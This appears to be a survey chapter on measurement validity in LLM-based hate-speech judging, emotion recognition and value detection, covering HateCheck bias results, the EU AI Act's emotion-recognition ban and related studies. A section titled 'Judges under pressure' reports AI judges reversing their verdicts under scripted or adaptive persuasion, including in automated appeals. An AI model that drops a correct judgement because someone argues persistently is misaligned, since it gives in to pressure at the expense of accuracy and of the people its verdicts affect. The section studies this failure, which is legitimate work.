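A model that agrees less with annotators when given a definition may still have applied it correctly. If a guideline exempts quotations but hurried annotators labelled them hateful, a model that follows the guideline will score lower against their labels. For one dataset, HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues also had to borrow a definition from an earlier project. Finding out whether the model or the annotators are wrong would require people to label the same texts under several definitions, criterion by criterion. The test with and without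 definitions also left out the strongest commercial models.

Written policies look better when a site has no labels of its own. Paschalides and colleagues trained small classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. One classifier scored 0.80 to 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but as low as 0.27 on other data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given each dataset's definition, scored between 0.68 and 0.98 without training on any of the datasets. Jev, a commercial service, came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on one dataset at about 3% of the cost.

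When a policy doesn't define a word like "rude", replacing annotators with a model doesn't settle what counts as rude, even if the model applies the policy sensibly. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same policy to two open models, which often disagreed over whether a post was "rude" or safe. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and they barely agreed (a kappa of 0.27). The two researchers preferred the same decision for only 40% of the posts that one model called rude and the other safe.

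### Changing only the name of the group

Several of these results use *HateCheck*, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built because accuracy on held-out data can hide a model's specific weaknesses. It contains 3,728 short sentences in 29 groups. Each group tests one ability, such as recognising a threat, a negation or a reply that quotes hate to oppose it. The researchers chose the abilities from earlier studies and interviews with civil society organisations. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but omits the tests on reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

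HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. GPT-6 Sol now scores 0.976 on its test sentences, but most of them are blunt, and they have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them.

Wang and Song, whose identity-swap study appeared in the opening section, used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven groups. They measured each group's excess error:

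Δ(*g*) = (1/*N*) Σₜ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − ⅙ Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*)]

Here *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model misclassifies template *t* when it names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups, and *N* is the number of templates. Suppose that, of ten hateful templates, the model misses one only when the template names women, which adds 1 to the total for women. It misses another for women and three other groups, which adds 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. It misses a third only for Muslims, which subtracts 1/6. It classifies the other seven correctly for every group, so the excess error for women is 1.33/10, or 13.3 percentage points.

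Wang and Song calculated this separately for the 325 hateful templates and the 96 harmless ones. Hy4 Preview missed 9.8% of the hateful sentences about women (32 of 325), compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 points. DeepSeek Flash's gap was about half as large, GLM-5.3-Flash's was 1.6 points, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had no clear gap. Because overall accuracy barely reflects such gaps, GPT-6 Sol's high score doesn't rule out a similar one.

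The models also had to explain each verdict. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as "strong personal dislike" without dehumanising or violent content. When the sentence was about trans people, it called the "strong disdain toward transgender people as a group" hate speech. Wang and Song used an automatic search to look for such patterns in the explanations. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women that it got right for other groups, and in 22 of them it either denied that the sentence targeted a group or treated it as personal. DeepSeek did so in 9 of 16.

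These explanations are weaker evidence than the gap in verdicts, which exists whatever caused it. A model that has answered "non-hateful" has to explain why the sentence isn't hateful, so its explanation will naturally differ from one that supports "hateful". When Hy4 missed sentences about immigrants, 60% of its explanations either denied that the sentence targeted a group or treated it as personal, compared with 73% when it missed sentences about women. The stated reasons also may not be the real causes. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, cites recent work by Betley and colleagues in which models' own values influenced their answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. Wang and Song accept this problem and treat the explanations as the criteria that the models state.

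### Adding the definition

HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, so adding it to the prompt should help if the models missed misogyny only because the prompt was vague. With the definition, Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. The definition may have helped somewhat, but neither change was statistically significant and both gaps clearly remained. DeepSeek still classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as violence against an individual, although it called the same sentence hateful for every other group.

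The definition raised Hy4's excess error for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status. For 13 sentences that Hy4 had previously caught, the explanations it generated cited this omission as the reason for no longer labeling the sentences hateful. That is a defensible literal reading of the definition. An operator who noticed these explanations could add "immigration status" and test the policy again, and written policies are supposed to make such repairs easy. The gap for women is harder to fix because the definition already covers them.

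The models also applied a broader definition of hate than HateCheck's in one respect. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. Of those 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups without special protection, such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed", which all four models labelled hateful but HateCheck labels non-hateful. GLM therefore classified "She should be killed" as hate speech but not the sentence about murdering "that woman", which it treated as exaggerated frustration. Those two verdicts are hard to justify together under either a broad or a narrow definition.

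Comparing identical templates also showed that one apparent bias came largely from differences between the groups' test sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about black people (10.4%), compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. But 8 of those errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points.

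All four models came from Chinese companies, and most were smaller, cheaper "Flash" versions, so the results can't show whether the strongest models have the same gap. The results still matter to researchers and sites that need to classify millions of comments, because they have good reason to choose a cheap model.

### Noticing a change of meaning

A valid judge must respond to relevant differences as well as ignore irrelevant ones, as measurement invariance requires. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in seven LLM judges asked to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence.

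The researchers made small edits to claims. Some changed only the style, for example by reordering clauses or changing the formatting. Others changed the meaning, for example by deleting "may" or changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Three people checked which edits made a claim stronger or broader. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaning edits.

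The judges were therefore about six times as likely to change a verdict when the meaning changed as when only the style did, but they missed about two-thirds of the meaning changes. They detected changes that made a claim broader more often than changes that made it more confident (38% compared with 26%). Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, still missed 44% of the meaning changes. Haiku and several of the other judges are small models, and stronger ones might do better.

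The figures do not apply directly to toxicity. HateCheck includes 600 pairs of sentences in which a small edit changes the correct label, and Wang and Song found that models got both sentences in a pair right about as often as their accuracy on single sentences would predict. A model that gets 96% of single sentences right, for example, would get about 92% of pairs right. The models evidently detect when an edit makes a blunt insult harmless. A closer equivalent of Chen and colleagues' test would change "throw them all in prison" to "throw the guilty ones in prison" and check whether the toxicity score falls.

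### Judges under pressure

A judge can also change its verdict on the same text. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models on 14 tasks involving safety, toxicity, political answers and AI-written text. Repeating a question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Up to ten turns of scripted objections, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, reversed 25–71% of verdicts. Arguments that another language model adapted to the conversation changed 62–91%.

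Verdicts on toxicity were among the more stable. On yes-or-no questions from ToxiGen, a toxicity dataset, expressing mild doubt changed 19% of verdicts and the adaptive persuader changed 69%. The researchers chose borderline items, so most rates would be lower on ordinary comments.

Under scripted pressure, 56–63% of the reversals moved away from the correct label, compared with 70% under adaptive pressure. *Jagged Judges* describes the pressure as corrupting, but the lower figures may mean only that correct and incorrect verdicts were equally likely to be reversed. If a judge is right about 60% of difficult items and an argument reverses its verdicts at random, about 60% of the reversals will be mistakes.

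This matters a great deal for automated appeals, where a user could have a chatbot argue their case until the verdict changes, but hardly at all for a classifier that processes each comment once and receives no reply. Such an appeals system would reward persistence more than a good case. Human moderators may also give in to persistent users, but the study did not test people under the same conditions.

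The nine models' verdicts tended to change most easily on the items they had disagreed about before any pressure was applied (an average correlation of about 0.59). A site with access to several models could therefore use their disagreement to decide which comments a person should review.

### How much hate there is depends on the model

Disagreement between models also affects research on how common hate is. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models on Singaporean social media comments. On 211 difficult comments, agreement with human labels (kappa) was only about 0.42 for the best model and 0.17 for the worst. Ferrara concludes that the absolute amount of hate is not well defined when language models do the labelling.

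The figure of 0.42 does not establish this, because it compares a model with people rather than with other models, and because the comments were unusually ambiguous. The same model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 0.91 on a more representative sample of 89.

That sample contains better evidence for Ferrara's conclusion. Phi-4 found all the comments that people had labelled hateful, and 91% of its flags were correct. A DeepSeek model found 44% of them, and 95% of its flags were correct. For every 100 hateful comments, Phi-4 would therefore flag about 110 comments and DeepSeek about 46. A researcher who counted flags would report more than twice as much hate with Phi-4 as with DeepSeek.

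Ferrara tested older models, but newer ones can also differ from each other. Paschalides and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the same definition and the same 1,924 HateXplain posts. Human annotators had labelled 31% of the posts hateful. The models' error rates imply that Luna flagged about 59% and Sol about 38%.

Comparisons of moderation systems have found similar inconsistency. Wang and Song cite an audit by Fasching and Lelkes (2025) in which systems based on language models labeled identical content differently, especially when it concerned certain groups. They also cite an earlier study by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in which commercial moderation services flagged too much in some cases and too little in others. A site that changes supplier may therefore remove different comments even if its policy stays the same.

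Ferrara responds by relying on relative findings, such as which groups people attack in which language, and by repeating the analysis with a second model. He reports absolute rates only as ranges checked against human labels. This approach is sensible, but relative findings are reliable only if the model makes similar errors in each category. In the small sample, Phi-4's agreement with people was perfect on the English comments but only 0.65 on the Malay ones, which it was given in machine translation.

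### Language models as stand-ins for raters

Some researchers hope that models can also imitate human raters, which would make it much cheaper to find out how people in many countries see a comment. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with the four groups of countries from their study of cultural values, having models predict whether most raters from each group would find an item unsafe. They trained two small models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each group would.

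The study compared the models with a rule that calls everything unsafe, which can score surprisingly well on F1. If 30% of items are unsafe, the rule finds all of them and 30% of its flags are correct, so its F1 is 0.46. The models beat the rule on two datasets, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three with ratings from all four groups. For two of those groups, every model scored about the same as the rule or lower.

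Some of the failure may come from the human ratings. Only a handful of people from each group rated each comment, so a second panel from the same countries might also have had trouble predicting the first panel's majority. Even so, the result gives little support for replacing those people with a prompt such as "answer as a rater from Brazil would". It also fits the earlier finding that a person's own past labels predict their judgements much better than their demographic group does.

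Saakyan and colleagues had more success with a smaller task, finding comments that need human raters from several cultures. They trained models to distinguish culturally sensitive comments, which only one group found unsafe, from comments that every group found safe. The better model had a modest F1 of 0.72. Half the test comments were culturally sensitive, so labelling every comment sensitive would have scored 0.67.

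Such a model could still save work. Suppose it catches 72% of sensitive comments and wrongly flags 28% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 comments, 100 of them sensitive, it would flag 324 for human raters, including 72 sensitive ones. A random sample of 324 would include only about 32 sensitive ones. The model would still miss 28 sensitive comments, so the site would also need to send raters some of the unflagged comments.

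## Emotion recognition from faces, voices and text

Developers can only check a toxicity score against other people's judgements. They could also check an emotion score against the person's own account, since a call-centre worker who frowns at her screen usually knows whether she is angry. But the labels behind many emotion recognition tools come from strangers who looked at a face or read a sentence, so these tools learn to predict what people appear to feel, which may differ from what they actually feel.

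### Feelings, movements and impressions

A tool that reports "angry: 0.8" could be measuring a person's feeling, the movement of their face or voice, or the impression they make on other people. Companies often treat these as the same thing. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Microsoft's description of its Emotion API, a service that Microsoft said would detect what a person in a video was feeling. In it, Microsoft describes emotions such as anger and disgust as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

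Facial movements are the easiest to check. Researchers describe them with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number, such as 4 for lowering the brow and 12 for pulling up the corners of the lips. Programs match expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit photographs of posed faces seen from the front. They do worse on everyday pictures, with accuracy below 83% and F1 below 0.65 in a 2017 contest between 38 programs. The equivalent for voices is measuring loudness, pitch or speed.

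A developer could validate a tool as a measure of impressions by showing the same clips to a sample of observers and testing whether the tool predicts the share who see anger. As with perceived toxicity, the developer has to decide whose impressions count.

Feelings are much harder to check. Barrett and colleagues report that no physical measurement reliably identifies anger. Sweating, for example, can increase, decrease or stay the same when people are angry, and it also increases in other emotions. Most researchers therefore ask people how they feel, or assume that a certain event causes a certain emotion. People can misreport their feelings or lack words for them, but a worker's own report is better evidence than a stranger's quick impression. A reasonable test would be to ask workers at random moments how they feel and compare their answers with the tool's output. Testers would also have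 to count how often the tool reports anger when the worker isn't angry.

Researchers themselves have confused facial movements with feelings. In a 1983 experiment, babies scowled when somebody took away a cookie, and the researchers concluded that seven-month-olds could express anger. The babies might equally have been confused or upset. Members of the same team later decided that these movements were signs of general distress.

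### Does a scowl mean anger?

From the 1970s the psychologist Paul Ekman argued that six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) have facial expressions that people everywhere share. His approach, basic emotion theory, holds that each emotion has a typical expression, such as a scowl for anger, which people may hide or modify to suit local manners. Other psychologists think expressions vary more than this theory allows, and that an angry person may scowl, smile or stare blankly, depending on the situation and the person's goals.

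Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on this question, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They asked how often the expected expression accompanies an emotion, which they call reliability (not agreement between repeated measurements). They also asked how rarely the expression appears without the emotion, which they call specificity.

The largest analysis Barrett and colleagues cite combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. By the standard Barrett and colleagues adopted, 20–40% is weak evidence and 70% or more is strong. The correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31.

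Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Specificity matters a great deal when a tool looks for rare emotions. Suppose the call-centre worker is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22% of those, which is 11 scowls. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments because she is concentrating, that adds about 48 more. A program that reported every scowl as anger would be right in only 11 of about 59 cases, and would miss 39 of the 50 angry moments.

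Inferring happiness from smiles has a similar problem. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

People produce the expected faces more often when researchers ask them to pose. This may show only that they share a stereotype of what anger looks like, and a tool trained on posed photographs could learn that stereotype. Posed faces also vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Observers also changed their judgements when they read the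 scenarios. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams, in which people see a different emotion once they learn she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

The two sides can interpret the same results differently. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect size of 0.13 for how often full expressions accompany their emotions, or 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with the predicted facial expressions.

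A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from Durán and Fernández-Dols's data. It describes the association as up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that they left out suitable studies, such as some on amusement, and that including them would have made the association stronger.

Both conclusions are reasonable for different purposes. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which matters for a theory of emotion, but it is a poor basis for judging one employee. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, someone who guessed from a stronger-than-average expression that the feeling was also stronger than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

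### Small-scale societies

If expressions evolved before people spread around the world, they should also appear in societies with little exposure to Western films and photographs. In Ekman's early work in Papua New Guinea, members of the Fore people posed the faces they would make in various stories. 34 American students then chose an emotion for each face from a list of six, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

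Later studies found less agreement. Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, did not label Ekman's photographs of the Fore as he had, even when they could choose from nine words. They saw anger or threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that he associated with fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

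Some of the earlier agreement probably arose because participants chose from a list of words. A person who sees a smile and a list with only one pleasant word can choose that word by elimination. Barrett and colleagues judge that studies in remote societies since 2008 give weak to moderate support for universality when participants chose from a list, and do not support it when participants used their own words.

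These experiments measured how people interpret faces. As of 2019, Barrett and colleagues could find no study that systematically recorded the spontaneous expressions of people in remote societies during emotional events. The Trobriand and Hadza results are therefore evidence against a universal way of interpreting faces, but they don't show whether people in those societies make the same faces as people elsewhere when they are afraid.

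### Six million videos

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) studied the expressions people make in everyday settings rather than how they label photographs. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India supplied 273,599 ratings of 186,744 short YouTube clips. The researchers used the ratings to train a program that gives facial movements one of 16 labels, such as "amusement", "pain" or "triumph".

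A second program sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 social contexts, including weddings, practical jokes and weightlifting. The researchers compared the links between expressions and contexts in 12 world regions. For example, expressions labelled "triumph" were common at sporting events in every region. 70% of the pattern was the same across regions.

The second program might have used people's faces to recognise the context, which would have created some of the links. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only their titles and descriptions to identify contexts. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

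In a commentary on the study, Barrett objected that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". This objection casts more doubt on the names of the expressions than on the pattern. If people in Brazil and Japan make the same face after a goal, they share that behaviour even if Brazilians would call it relief and the raters called it triumph. But the labels could also hide regional differences. If the raters called two kinds of smile "amusement", but people in one region mainly use one of them when embarrassed, the program would make the regions look more alike than they are. Clips also had fewer than 1.5 ratings on average, so the program learned mostly from one person's opinion of each clip.

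Even a perfect version of the study would show when people make certain faces, not what they feel. Cowen told Scientific American that the team was not claiming to infer feelings from facial movements. His co-author Dacher Keltner went further in a University of California article by Anwar, saying that the results support Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal. That conclusion also assumes that the faces reflect what people feel, but a person who smiles at a wedding may be happy, polite or both.

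A later study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), addresses the objection about raters. In it, 5,833 people in six countries imitated faces from photographs and rated them for 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. This method is a better way to find out what a face means to people in each country, but it still measures impressions. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-related AI.

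*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring what people feel. It used 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A tool could use these dimensions, but average differences between experiences may still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment.

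### What readers see in a text

Annotators who label emotion in text have only the words to judge from. GoEmotions, a widely used Google dataset from 2020, has about 58,000 English Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Usually three raters, all native English speakers in India, judged each comment. At least two raters chose the same label for 94% of comments, but at least three did so for only 31%. The comments' writers did not take part, so the labels cannot be used to check whether the raters guessed correctly.

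*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) defines its target more carefully. It covers nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, many of them from Africa and Asia, and its labels are meant to show what most people would think the speaker felt. Suppose somebody writes "I'm so happy for you both" about an ex-partner's wedding, and 80% of readers see joy. A model that predicts 80% is right about how readers interpret the text, even if the writer was miserable.

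This target also makes sense for texts that don't express anyone's real feelings. The Algerian Arabic texts come from a translated novel, and ChatGPT generated some of the Hindi and Marathi ones. Readers can agree that a fictional character sounds sad even though nobody felt that sadness.

However, the rule for combining judgements doesn't quite fit the definition. Annotators rate each emotion from 0 to 3, and an emotion counts as present if at least two people rate it 1 or higher and the average is above 0.5. If five people rate anger 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the text counts as angry, although most of them saw no anger.

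Muhammad and colleagues report how often two random halves of the annotators would give a text the same intensity level. The figure is above 60% in every language, which they consider reliable. But this measure, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, doesn't correct for chance. If each half independently rated a random 80% of the texts as 0, they would match on at least 64% of them.

The datasets are also hard to compare across cultures. The English dataset had 122 annotators, while the Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba datasets had three each. The English texts came from social media and the Yoruba texts from news. If anger is more common in one dataset than another, the reason could be culture, the type of text or how three annotators applied the labels.

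Muhammad and colleagues tested five large language models on emotion recognition, including Qwen2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models had difficulty even in English and German, and generally did worse in languages with little training data. In Yoruba, the best macro-F1, which averages the scores for each emotion, was only about 27 out of 100. Small changes to the question's wording also affected the results in English.

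The models did best in Hindi, Marathi and Tatar. Muhammad and colleagues attribute this to the large share of texts in those languages with a single emotion. The Hindi and Marathi scores may also be higher because annotators wrote many of the sentences to express emotions, which could make them clearer than ordinary posts. In less common languages, the models did significantly better with English instructions. With those instructions, however, the model classifies Yoruba texts using English emotion words, which may not match the distinctions Yoruba speakers make.

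Newer models would probably score higher, but a higher score would only mean better predictions of what the annotators perceived. Others who use the data can easily forget this limit. The same team used the data for a competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*. One entry, *PromotionGo at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), describes the labels as the emotions "most likely experienced by the speaker, as inferred from the text", although nobody had tested whether the speakers were likely to have experienced them.

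### The European ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, in the Act's preamble, says that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations and even within one person. It cites the systems' "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had identified in the research. It also says that such systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights.

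The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under this interpretation, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, because this only records a movement, but an employer may not use a missing smile to infer that a worker is unhappy. The ban still applies if the result is described as an "angry attitude", so a vendor probably couldn't avoid it by saying that its tool reports only how angry an employee seems.

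The ban applies only to biometric data, such as faces, voices, gestures and the rhythm of typing. It prohibits an employer from inferring a worker's anger from how she types, but not from what she writes. This difference is hard to justify on scientific grounds, since a reader can also misjudge the emotion behind an email.

The ban also does not cover customers, so a call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger but not those of its own staff. The scientific basis for analysing callers is no better than for analysing staff, so the main reason for the difference is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. Even a perfectly accurate tool would be illegal in many workplaces.

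The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Medical uses don't include general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression, and safety uses must protect life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Systems that detect a driver's fatigue fall outside the ban because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee understand colleagues, but this purpose doesn't make the tool more accurate, and a wrong reading could mislead the employee.

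The scope of the ban is still partly unclear. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether it covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The Forum also notes that the article mentions emotions but not intentions, such as a plan to resign, while the Commission's guidelines treat the ban as covering both.

Regulators had already acted against emotion recognition under data protection law. In a 2022 case, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the rules by using AI to analyse employees' and customers' emotions in voice recordings, and ordered it to stop.

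Enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. Emotion recognition outside work and education is in a high-risk category, so customers may wait longer for those protections. The EU added prohibitions to the same article on 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

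### How emotion differs from toxicity

If a call-centre worker was concentrating and not angry, a tool that reported anger was wrong, even if nine out of ten colleagues thought she looked angry. She can say whether she was angry, but nobody has the same authority over whether a comment is toxic. The comment's writer can explain what he meant and its target can say that it hurt, but other people can accept both accounts and still disagree about whether it was toxic.

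Under the causal theory of validity, a tool measures an attribute validly if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A tool that claims to measure feelings meets the first condition more easily than a toxicity classifier, because feelings exist. The second condition is harder to meet, and for faces, the evidence suggests that changes in feeling affect the score only weakly and not in the same way for everyone.

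Emotion words can still have some of the problems of umbrella concepts. Barrett and colleagues point out that "anger" covers many different states, and that some Chinese emotion words refer to states that English speakers don't count as emotions. The worker might say she was irritated, and her manager might reply that irritation is a kind of anger. But they would be arguing over what to call her state, which is a smaller dispute than one over whether a political comment deserves condemnation.

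Perceived emotion is much closer to perceived toxicity. When a Trobriand Islander sees a threat in a gasping face and an American sees fear, both may be accurately reporting how the face looks to them. A tool could predict both impressions, but its developer would have to state whose impression each score represents. If the developer tested the tool only against American observers, a high anger score could support the claim that Americans would probably think a worker looks angry. A manager who disciplines her for *being* angry relies on a claim that the developer never tested.

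## Detecting values, moral content and abstract ideas

A worker can confirm that she was angry, but nobody can confirm in the same way that a painting deserves the tag "freedom". Even the painter can't, because a painting may suggest freedom by accident, or fail to suggest it even though the painter meant it to.

### Tagging a picture with "freedom"

When a program tags a photograph "dog", people can check the tag by looking for a dog, but there is no equivalent object to look for when the tag is "freedom". Martinez Pandiani and Presutti describe three levels of meaning in images. The lowest covers edges and colours, the middle covers objects and people, and the highest covers emotions, symbols and abstract ideas. They found that scholars agree fairly well on what belongs to the lower two levels but not on what belongs to the highest. A bird, a broken chain and an empty road can all suggest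 freedom without looking alike, and the road can just as easily suggest loneliness.

*AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025) measured how much people vary in the ideas they see in images. Five people looked at each of 675 photographs, and each named three ideas or feelings that it conveyed. Only about 10% of the answers for a photograph came from more than one viewer, partly because "calm" and "peace", for example, counted as different answers. But people also disagreed when they only judged ideas that others had suggested. When five raters judged how well 63 of the images represented particular ideas, their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.19).

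Some labels do fit better than others. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), people rated how well icons matched their abstract labels, and the average was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for random pairs. Icons are an easy case because many of them follow conventions. Still, a label can be clearly reasonable even when several others are too, and a test that accepts only one answer will count some reasonable answers as errors.

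Researchers often don't define what they want a program to find. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti reviewed 38 papers on "high-level" image understanding, including attempts to predict the beauty of women's faces, the crime rate near a street and whether a photograph made a politician look trustworthy. Eight works came close to tagging abstract ideas. Their macro-F1 scores, where available, ranged from 0.15 to 0.25. The best result came from a model trained on a million images, but one trained on about 14,000 reached 0.23.

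Martinez Pandiani and Presutti had to calculate the 0.25 figure themselves by averaging the results for words they considered abstract enough. They left out politicians' names but included "Thursday" and "Tuesday" as well as "justice".

### Art, advertisements and the American flag

Martinez Pandiani, Lazzari and Presutti, in *Stitching Gaps*, used 14,795 images from ARTstract, a dataset in which a vacuum cleaner advertisement is labelled "death". Each image had one of seven labels: comfort, danger, death, fitness, freedom, power or safety. The dataset's makers assigned these by searching the images' existing tags and descriptions for words associated with each label. For "freedom", the words were "freedom", "liberty" and "America", so a picture tagged "America" counted as a picture of freedom, whatever it showed. The word groups came from earlier research on advertising, and Martinez Pandiani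 and colleagues warn that they often reflect Western symbols.

In an early test with eight labels, the best of three trained networks matched the dataset's label for 43% of the pictures. Random guessing among eight equally common labels would match 12.5%. All three networks often misclassified pictures involving "power". Their F1 scores were 0.42 to 0.45, but the same two types of network scored only 0.23 and 0.24 in *Stitching Gaps*, so the choice of images and the training method probably affect these scores a great deal. ViT, a newer type of network, reached 0.30.

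To improve on this, Martinez Pandiani and colleagues added explicit facts about each picture. Eight ready-made programs recorded details such as its objects, main colours, art style and likely emotional effect. They linked most of these facts to ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and turned the resulting network into numbers. They then measured each picture's similarity to 700 reference pictures, 100 for each label, once using the facts and once using ViT. A classifier that used the two combined lists of similarities scored 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the facts alone and 0.30 for the better version of ViT alone.

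Some examples suggest why the combination helped. For one picture labelled "freedom", most of the pictures ViT rated most similar showed the American flag, while the facts led to landscapes labelled "comfort". For another, the facts led to pictures of the Statue of Liberty, and ViT found nothing relevant. But the flag is a particularly good clue to freedom when the label's definition includes the word "America". A higher score may only mean that the classifier learned the dataset's associations better.

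The researchers wanted to add the situated knowledge that people use to interpret images, but programs supplied all the facts about individual pictures. People contributed only indirectly, for example through the reactions to art that trained the emotion program. The database records who or what made each association, along with details such as the time, place and model, and this record may prove more useful than the gain of 0.03. If viewers from several countries contributed, a user could see that a cross suggested death to some and comfort to others. The classifier would lose this information because it gives each picture only one label.

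### Schwartz's values in political texts

Developers usually base value detectors for text on a psychological theory instead of a collection of tags. The most common choice is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, whose refined version has 19 values, including achievement, tradition and humility. According to *EAVIT* (2025), Kiesel and colleagues introduced the systematic detection of values in arguments in 2022, with a dataset of about 5,000 examples. The ValueEval competitions followed, and the 2023 winner had an F1 of 0.56.

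The 2024 competition tested systems on single sentences. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) reports that the best English system made its decisions in stages to avoid finding values that weren't there. Such errors are a risk because about half of the roughly 74,000 English sentences express no value. Annotators found humility in only 0.24% of the training sentences, so researchers prefer macro-F1, which gives rare values the same weight as common ones.

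The annotators also marked whether a sentence described a value as attained or constrained, but researchers sometimes merge the two labels. "The new law protects press freedom" and "The new law ends press freedom" could then get the same label. A detector trained on merged labels can estimate which values a text is about, but not which ones the writer supports.

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested whether giving models more of the theory helps. They wrote 58 short notes containing definitions, advice on borderline cases and contrasts between similar values. With each sentence, the model received the two notes that a search program ranked closest to it. The notes improved the results of every type of model, whether it saw a single sentence or the whole document. In a further test with random notes, the smaller trained models seemed to benefit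 from any notes about the values, while the large language models benefited from the notes' relevance.

Definitions therefore helped more consistently here than in the hate speech tests by Paschalides and colleagues, where they reduced agreement with the labels as often as they increased it. Perhaps a model needs more guidance to choose among 19 similar values than to decide whether a text is hate speech.

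### Using the circle of values

Schwartz's theory also makes claims about how the values are related. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, measure the distance between the values in positions *i* and *j* as:

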